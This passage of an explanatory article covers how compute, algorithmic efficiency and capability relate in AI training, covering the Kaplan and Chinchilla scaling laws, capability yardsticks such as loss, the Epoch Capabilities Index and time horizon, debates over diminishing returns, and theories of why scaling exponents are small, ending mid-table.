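# Whether compute efficiency gains translate into AI capability gains, and why capability grows more slowly than compute

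## What compute, efficiency and capability measure

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems mainly by putting more computation into training and by finding methods and data that make a given amount of computation go further. Training runs have grown several times larger each year, and Anson Ho, in a 2026 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, judged that the computation required for a given level of ability also falls several-fold each year. Yet the scores researchers use to measure ability rise in small steps. How much ability the added computation and efficiency produce matters for any forecast of AI progress, and most for forecasts about AI systems that take over AI research. Such systems would find new efficiency gains, and the outcome would depend on how much ability those gains produced.

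An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run the model on enormous quantities of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the text better. Researchers call the arithmetic this takes "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation, used in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

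### Training, experimental and inference compute

Training compute usually means the compute used in only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total.

Researchers use experimental compute for test runs to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Because chips are idle more often during experiments, experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of computing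 operations than of spending.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time it runs, including for any reasoning it produces before it answers. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents for investors, that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024 and about $5 billion on R&D compute.

Most published efficiency figures cover only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown, in an early analysis for OpenAI (2020), excluded the total cost of development. They noted, however, that a more efficient method lets researchers run more experiments in the same time and for the same money, so efficiency gains in training can speed up the search for further gains.

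### Efficiency as a shift of the curve

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that achieves the same result as another with half the compute is twice as efficient. The term "algorithmic" is a little narrow, since better training data also lowers the compute requirement. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that data may account for much of the measured gain, and he prefers the term "software progress".

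On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, where each equal step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute, models of different sizes trained with the same method lie along a rising line. A better method moves this line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Because the line slopes upwards, the new line is also higher than the old one, and the vertical distance between them is the extra capability gained from the same compute.

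Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so it combines both sources of progress in one number. Hernandez and Brown compared this to adjusting for inflation, since a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

For a single improvement, the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows:

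1. Measure the performance of a model trained as well as possible with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, one of the cases Davidson and colleagues studied, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore more than 20. The size of the gain depends on the test as well as the improvement. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, a method that trains a model on human examples and preferences, above 3,900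 for following instructions but found no gain on many standard language tests. Some improvements also increase the compute needed to run the model. On many benchmarks, encouraging a model to think step by step improved performance by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would, but it took roughly ten times as much inference compute.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and a developer's model scores 140 after a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A new method then makes training ten times more efficient. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real indices.

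The relation between score and compute here is logarithmic. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to obtain it, so the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With efficiency before the new method set at 1, the rule for the index is

score = 140 + 10 × log₁₀(effective compute / 10²⁵).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency | Effective compute | Score |
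|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ | 140 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | 10²⁵ | 140 |
| 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ | 150 |
| 10²⁵ | 100 | 10²⁷ | 160 |

The developer can reach the old score with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute as before and gain 10 points. It can also split the benefit by using a little under a third of the original compute and scoring 145.

In this example, efficiency gains translate fully into capability, because a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the score by exactly as much as ten times more compute does. Each tenfold gain adds 10 points, so as efficiency goes from 1 to 10 to 100, the score goes from 140 to 150 to 160. A slowly rising score is therefore compatible with complete translation. Showing that efficiency gains fail to reach capability would take further evidence, for example that a tenfold efficiency gain raises the score by less than tenfold compute does.

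That can happen. In the example, the new line is assumed to run parallel to the old one, so the method helps small and large runs by the same factor. Later evidence casts doubt on this assumption. Ho also points to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation makes it possible to reproduce an existing level of capability with much less compute. But a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use it to get beyond the best model that 10²⁵ FLOP has produced, because there is no better model to learn from. Distillation therefore moves the line to the left only over the range that developers have already covered.

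### Wider access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain. Through the access effect, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, each developer can achieve more with the same investment. The paper's "compute efficiency" relates performance to dollars, so it also counts cheaper hardware, which algorithmic efficiency leaves out.

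The invented index illustrates both effects. A large developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 150 under the old method, and a small one that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 130. If both adopt the tenfold better method, they score 160 and 140. After a second gain of the same size, the small developer reaches the large one's original score of 150, but the large one now scores 170 and is still 20 points ahead.

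Once a model reaches a performance ceiling, where further gains hardly improve its usefulness at a task, the leader gets little from the performance effect, while the access effect continues as before. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Rapidly falling costs for an existing capability are therefore good evidence about access but rather weak evidence about how fast the best systems improve.

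### Four yardsticks of capability

The most basic yardstick is loss, a model's average error in predicting text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Lower is better. The equation from which Ho and colleagues start relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

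L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. Both are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, set by the exponent (here α or β). If, for illustration, the reducible loss fell with compute to the power of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut it by 11 per cent. With a reducible loss of 0.5 and an irreducible loss of 1.5, that would lower the total loss by less than 3 per cent.

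Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions in a fixed test that a model gets right, is easier to interpret but has limits at both ends. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on a four-option test, and mistakes in the questions can put 100 per cent out of reach. Between these limits, scores tend to follow an S-curve as models improve. Suppose that every 10 points on the invented index multiply the odds of a correct answer by five. A model that starts at 50 per cent then moves to 83, 96 and 99 per cent. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the index by the same amount, but raises accuracy by 33 percentage points at first, then 13, and then 3. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the amount of inference compute, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect different test conditions.

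The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to overcome the limits of single tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one statistical model to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score follows an S-curve, rising as capability increases relative to difficulty. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. The method assumes that a single number can describe capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark with images than their overall scores predicted.

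Time horizon expresses capability in human working time. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Hours are easy to understand, but the measurement is rough. METR (2026) gives historical error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

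### Why "more slowly" needs a scale

Unlike a time horizon of zero minutes, an ECI score of zero has no inherent meaning. The statistical model behind the index fits the data equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale, so its users have to choose a zero and a unit. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original paper's scale, where zero was the difficulty of an easy benchmark, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the release. GPT-5's score is therefore 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 46 or 35 per cent higher on the second. These percentages depend on the choice of scale and don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

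Differences between scores are more informative. By design, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, and a change in the trend's slope means faster or slower progress. But this depends on the S-curve that the method assumes. A different curve could stretch the upper part of the scale and keep every model in the same order. Time horizon already stretches it this way. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to roughly a sixteenfold increase.

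Economists compare growth rates with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output for a 1 per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. In a power law it equals the exponent. Capability grows more slowly than compute, in this precise sense, if its elasticity with respect to compute is below one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arrive at a rough figure of 6.5, which would mean that capability grows much faster than compute. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, however, so that each additional point multiplies it by about 2.7. The same estimate looks very different on other scales, as some simple arithmetic shows:

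| Measure of capability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Elasticity with respect to compute |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | rises by 15 per cent | about 0.04 (at a score of 150) |
| Time horizon, at one doubling per 5 points | grows 16-fold | about 0.9 |
| Exponential of the ECI | grows almost 500-million-fold | 6.5 |

All three rows describe the same models using the same underlying data. Capability grows far more slowly than compute in the first row, at almost the same rate in the second, and several times faster in the third.

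Algorithmic efficiency largely avoids this difficulty because it compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same capability. Changing the capability scale relabels the vertical axis of the graph but leaves the horizontal distance between the curves unchanged. Models of automated research can also avoid the difficulty. If a different scale doubles the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, it halves the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. The strength of the feedback depends on the product of these two elasticities, which stays the same.

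## Training runs of different sizes

The most controlled evidence on how much a model gains from extra compute comes from scaling experiments. Researchers train many models with the same method, change only the size of the run, and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They can also use this curve to estimate the benefit of an efficiency gain, as long as a threefold gain helps a model exactly as much as three times the compute would. These experiments measure results as loss, and the percentages below are falls in loss unless another scale is given.

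### Kaplan's power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, which are the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its amount varied from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For each amount of compute, the team looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss. Over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, the best results lay close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is how a power law looks:

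L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how one cuts the text into tokens. The scaling exponent of 0.050 determines the returns:

- Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so loss falls by about 11 per cent.
- A threefold efficiency gain, if it works like three times the compute, multiplies loss by 0.95, a fall of about 5 per cent.
- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times the compute.

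The equation has no irreducible loss term, so taken literally it lets loss fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not happen, but they saw no flattening in their data. They did notice that two of their fitted laws would eventually contradict each other. They estimated that datasets should grow only slowly as compute increased, and at some point the compute law would predict a lower loss than datasets of that size could support. They placed this point near 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7, uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, and expected the trend to break down there or earlier.

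### Chinchilla and the split between parameters and data

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind repeated the exercise with larger models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how a developer should divide a given compute budget between a larger model and more training text.

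In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes with each. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to use the data, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. Loss plotted against model size therefore forms a valley, with the best size for that budget at the bottom. From the positions of the nine valleys, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase both about 3.2-fold. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data.

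DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every task, so training a smaller model on more data was a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The disagreement with Kaplan seems to come largely from how his team counted parameters and from its use of small models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used Hoffmann's equation to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range and left embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan had done. The simulated data gave nearly the same recommendation as Kaplan's. Hoffmann and colleagues also point to Kaplan's fixed learning-rate schedule, which made short training runs look less effective than they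 could have been.

### Two laws, two answers

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation that relates loss to parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and obtained

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the irreducible loss. To obtain loss as a function of compute, one has to choose the N and D that give the lowest loss while 6 × N × D equals the compute budget. At that optimum, both shrinking terms fall at the same rate as compute grows. With exponents α and β for parameters and data, the exponent for compute is

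αβ / (α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

With a scaling exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute, which is far less than a million times.

Hoffmann's numbers need a correction, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours in one of the paper's graphs, fitted the same equation again, and got a noticeably different result. The published exponents were too coarsely rounded, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The reported error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected equation is

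L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

It implies that a compute-efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team chose that ratio for Chinchilla, although their own fitted equation implied about 70. The compute exponent rises to 0.178.

| | Kaplan, total loss | Hoffmann, reducible loss | Corrected fit, reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.178 |
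| Fall from 3 times the compute | 5% | 16% | 18% |
| Fall from 10 times the compute | 11% | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 1,000,000 times | about 90 times | about 49 times |

The corrected figure of 49 is uncertain. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error changes it to about 40 or 60.

The answers differ so much because they refer to different quantities. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected equation gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible and 0.16 reducible. Ten times more compute, well divided between model size and data, would lower the reducible part by a third, to about 0.10, but it would lower total loss by less than 3 per cent, to 1.92. No amount of compute could halve the total, because the irreducible part would remain.

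Hoffmann's law therefore predicts slower improvement in total loss than Kaplan's, at least for large runs. In the corrected equation, the exponent for total loss at any point is 0.178 times the reducible share. At Chinchilla's scale this share is about 8 per cent, which gives 0.014. The exponent equals Kaplan's 0.050 where the loss is about 2.5. A well-divided run reaches that level with roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, which is not far from the size of Kaplan's largest experiments. The two teams used different text and tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Kaplan's straight line was a good local approximation to a curve that flattens as compute grows.

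Reducible loss is probably the better guide to what efficiency gains are worth, because nobody can improve the rest. But researchers cannot observe the irreducible loss and have to infer it from the curve. The correction raised that estimate from 1.69 to 1.82, and the estimated reducible loss of a Chinchilla-sized model fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

### What newer studies have changed

Later studies still find that loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published compute exponents, including values of 0.048 and 0.052 for total loss, which are very close to Kaplan's 0.050. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) compared exponential and power-law fits to the data. With one exception, the power laws had squared errors at least five times smaller. They also found that leaving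 out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size, so it is misleading to compare Kaplan's exponent directly with later ones that account for that loss.

Hoffmann's formula now looks like a convenient approximation. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that it has little theoretical support and often fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an equation in which the effects of parameters and data interact, as in one of Kaplan's formulas, instead of adding up. On one collection of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula, although the two errors were almost equal for the most distant extrapolations.

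If every model in an experiment gets 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always grow together, and it is impossible to tell from the results which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows mathematically that such an experiment leaves the parameters of the fitted equation poorly determined. A smaller problem is that not all the model sizes listed in Hoffmann's paper match the models' published dimensions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculates the sizes from those dimensions and gets 1,156 million parameters for a model listed at 1,266 million. The difference changes the parameter term of the equation by only about 3 per cent for that model.

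Developers still use scaling laws to plan very large runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and correctly predicted its final loss on an internal collection of code. Predictions of how best to split compute between model size and training data are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

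### Are these poor returns?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks so. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by loss. Kaplan's exponent then means that accuracy grows with the twentieth root of compute, so the compute required grows with the twentieth power of the desired accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but they rarely have powers above three in mind. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He writes that in most areas of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would take a constant need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

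He thinks efficiency gains do not change this. If the compute required is a constant times the twentieth power of accuracy, a threefold efficiency gain divides the constant by three but leaves the exponent unchanged. The next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times more effective compute than the last.

The twentieth power depends on measuring accuracy as one divided by total loss, which can never rise beyond a fixed limit because part of the loss is irreducible. If accuracy instead means one divided by reducible loss, the power drops to 6.5 with Hoffmann's exponents and to 5.6 with the corrected ones. Both powers are still high by Ord's standards, so his conclusion holds in a weaker form. Total loss would bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes even if its reducible part followed a perfect power law, because the irreducible part does not shrink. The bend in Hoffmann's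 loss curve therefore does not by itself support Ord's inference that the returns are worse than a power law.

Ord himself separates progress per unit of resources, which he considers poor, from progress over time, which he considers impressive. A short calculation shows how both can be true. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that efficiency gains cut the compute required to a third each year, which together multiply effective compute by 12. How long it takes to halve the loss then depends on the law and on which inputs keep growing:

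| | Effective compute needed | Compute and efficiency grow (12 times a year) | Only efficiency grows (3 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve total loss, Kaplan's law | 1,000,000 times | 5.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Halve reducible loss, Hoffmann's law | 90 times | 1.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Halve reducible loss, corrected fit | 49 times | 1.6 years | 3.5 years |

The trend in the first row cannot continue for long, because Kaplan's line ignores the irreducible loss. The last column applies to forecasts in which AI systems keep finding better methods while the stock of chips stays the same. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, each halving takes a little over twice as long without growth in physical compute. Efficiency might improve faster with automated researchers, or slower without new chips for experiments.

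Another reply is that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict, as the writer Gwern argues in a short note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. In the usual sense, a power law with a small exponent has diminishing returns from the first run, so pointing them out reveals nothing new about the state of the field. By Gwern's definition, the successful forecast of GPT-4's loss is evidence against diminishing returns, even though GPT-4 used far more compute than its predecessor. This definition suits someone who wants to know whether progress is about to stall, but Ord's is more useful for working out how much capability a given efficiency gain produces, because that depends on the size of the exponent.

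### Small falls in loss, large gains in use

The most important objection to Ord is that a small fall in loss may bring a large improvement in capability. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves by imagining a string of random tokens added to every text. No model can predict random tokens, so total loss would rise by a constant amount and every real improvement would be a smaller percentage of it, although the models had learned just as much. They suggested that near the irreducible loss, even a small decrease in the remaining distance could mean a significant improvement in quality.

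A comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla shows, with two reservations, that a modest efficiency gain can change task scores far more than it changes loss. By the corrected equation, Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data had about the same effect as doubling Gopher's compute. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the results that Hoffmann and colleagues report correspond to a loss of 2.05 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a fall of about 4 per cent. Accuracy rose from 60.0 to 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 54.4 to 65.1 per cent on BIG-bench, a varied set of language tasks. Not all of the improvement came from the split, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla was more likely to have seen some of the test text before,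 because it was trained on four times more data.

This can happen because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of arithmetic. Sums make up a tiny fraction of all text, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. Learning those rules barely changes the average loss, but makes the model much more useful for arithmetic. Ord accepts the general point, writing that the real-world effects of AI may grow much faster with resources than the technical measures do, and that a developer may rationally keep paying steep costs if the system could eventually do a large share of human work. His argument therefore concerns the resources needed to lower loss and leaves open how valuable lower loss is.

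### Do small developers catch up?

If returns keep shrinking, a large developer's extra spending should buy it less and less of an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues modeled this by comparing a leader, whose training spending grows 3.57-fold each year, with a small developer that spends $1,000 on every run. Each year, cheaper hardware multiplies both developers' computation per dollar by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply their effective compute by 2.8. Both train on the same kind of text, and their models' loss follows a scaling law close to Hoffmann's, with a compute exponent of 0.155 and an irreducible loss of 1.7.

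Starting both developers at $1,000, the paper's equations give the following results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

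The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the small developer by a growing factor. Under Kaplan's much flatter scaling law, it peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gap changes little if the leader's growth slows or stops after five years. They conclude that limits on training compute may not prevent advanced capabilities from spreading widely for long.

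The last column of the table, however, shows that the ratio between the two losses keeps growing even as the difference between them goes towards zero. Whether small developers catch up therefore depends on which of the two numbers matters for the task. Three of the same researchers took up this problem a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test. On a measure without a limit, it generally closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The paper illustrates this with two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. Once cheap models get nearly everything right, this engineer has little reason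 to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible tasks and keeps benefiting from larger training runs. The invented capability index, which gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, also has no upper limit. On that scale, the leader in Gundlach's model would pull ahead by another 5.5 points every year.

The historical data do not settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed substantially. But this comparison uses the price of running a model, which falls for separate reasons. To compare models by training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough proxy, and by that measure the gap appeared constant or even widening.

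Their model also assumes that small developers get every new method as soon as the leader does, and that all developers keep training on the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues consider the second assumption more doubtful, because developers increasingly use synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This training may give a leader's models skills that the shared text does not contain, and a scaling law for predicting that text would not account for them.

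## Theories of why further gains cost more

A scaling law describes how fast loss falls as compute grows, but not why it falls so slowly. Ord assumes that better methods will leave the law's small exponent unchanged, which would be true if the exponent comes from the nature of language. If it comes from how developers choose data or build models, better methods might change it. Researchers have not agreed on the cause. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identified at least three distinct explanations and described the causes as poorly understood.

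Most theories treat parameters and training data separately. If α and β are the exponents for parameters and data, the exponent for compute split well between the two is again αβ / (α + β). Exponents in this section are for reducible loss unless otherwise stated.

### Filling a surface of many dimensions

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Real inputs occupy only a small part of this space. They lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions of this surface, d:

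1. The model divides the surface into small regions and approximates the right answer separately in each. With N parameters it can manage roughly N regions.
2. Halving the width of every region takes 2 times as many regions on a line, 4 times as many on a sheet, 8 times as many in a solid, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The width of a region is therefore proportional to N^(−1/d).
3. Many networks build their approximation from flat pieces. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight line drawn along it grows with the square of the line's length, so halving the width divides the gap by 4.
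4. The usual loss functions grow with the square of the gap, so halving the width divides the loss by 16.

Together these steps make loss proportional to N^(−4/d), so the exponent is 4/d.

| Dimensions of the surface | Parameter exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the parameters | Parameters needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 68% | 4 times |
| 20 | 0.2 | 37% | 32 times |
| 40 | 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times |

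*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again gives an exponent of about 4/d. If the exponents for model size and data are both 4/d, the exponent for compute is 2/d, or 0.05 for a 40-dimensional surface. Sharma and Kaplan did not derive an exponent for compute, because a theory of compute would also have to explain how training finds a good solution.

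The argument assumes that when either model size or data is increased, the other is already plentiful. When a developer keeps a small model and only adds data, Bahri and colleagues predict that the loss falls faster, with an exponent of 1 whatever the data look like, and their experiments support this. But the loss can fall only to a floor set by the size of the model.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial tasks, where they could control the number of dimensions. A "teacher" network with random parameters computed outputs from 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. The team estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. In another test, they added two functions of three inputs each. The surface then had about six dimensions,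 but loss fell as fast as on a three-dimensional one, because a network can learn the two functions separately. So 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, and loss can fall faster with scale on tasks with a simple internal structure.

Real data give weaker support. A small image classifier matched the prediction well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, but Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear across several such collections. For language, Sharma and Kaplan used Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. That is consistent with the lower limit, but the limit is too loose to have predicted the exponent. Replacing Kaplan's exponent, which describes total loss, with the 0.348 from the corrected version of Hoffmann's equation widens the gap, because 0.348 implies only about 11 dimensions.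 The measurement is also doubtful, since the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

The theory can be tested only if d, the dimension of the surface, is measured separately. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for chemistry models and uses the theory to infer that d is at least 7.4. Because it assumes the theory, this result adds no evidence for it.

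### Common skills first, rare skills later

Another explanation is based on how often a model needs each piece of knowledge. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes a program that memorises the right answer for every feature it has seen, such as a word, and fails on any feature it has not. The program soon sees the common features, and those it has yet to see are increasingly rare.

Suppose the k-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is a positive number. This is a Zipf distribution, named after a similar pattern in word frequencies. The power law follows in three steps:

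1. After D examples, the program has met most features with a frequency above about 1/D. The rarest of these has a rank K proportional to D^(1/(1+a)).
2. The remaining errors come from features ranked beyond K. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/K^a.
3. Substituting K gives an error proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)).

In Hutter's model, the data exponent is 0.5 when a = 1 and only 0.09 when a = 0.1. Improvement is slow because of the long tail of rare features. If there were a fixed number of equally common features, the model's error would fall exponentially as data grew.

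Hutter calls his program totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, and it covers only scaling with data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to neural networks. They suppose that models learn separate skills, called quanta, starting with those that most often help predict the text. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, and the parameter exponent equals a.

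In a small example with a = 1, the most common skill accounts for 61 per cent of all predictions, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. We also assume that a model must see a skill in use 100 times to learn it.

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a skill not yet learned | Frequency of the rarest skill learned | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
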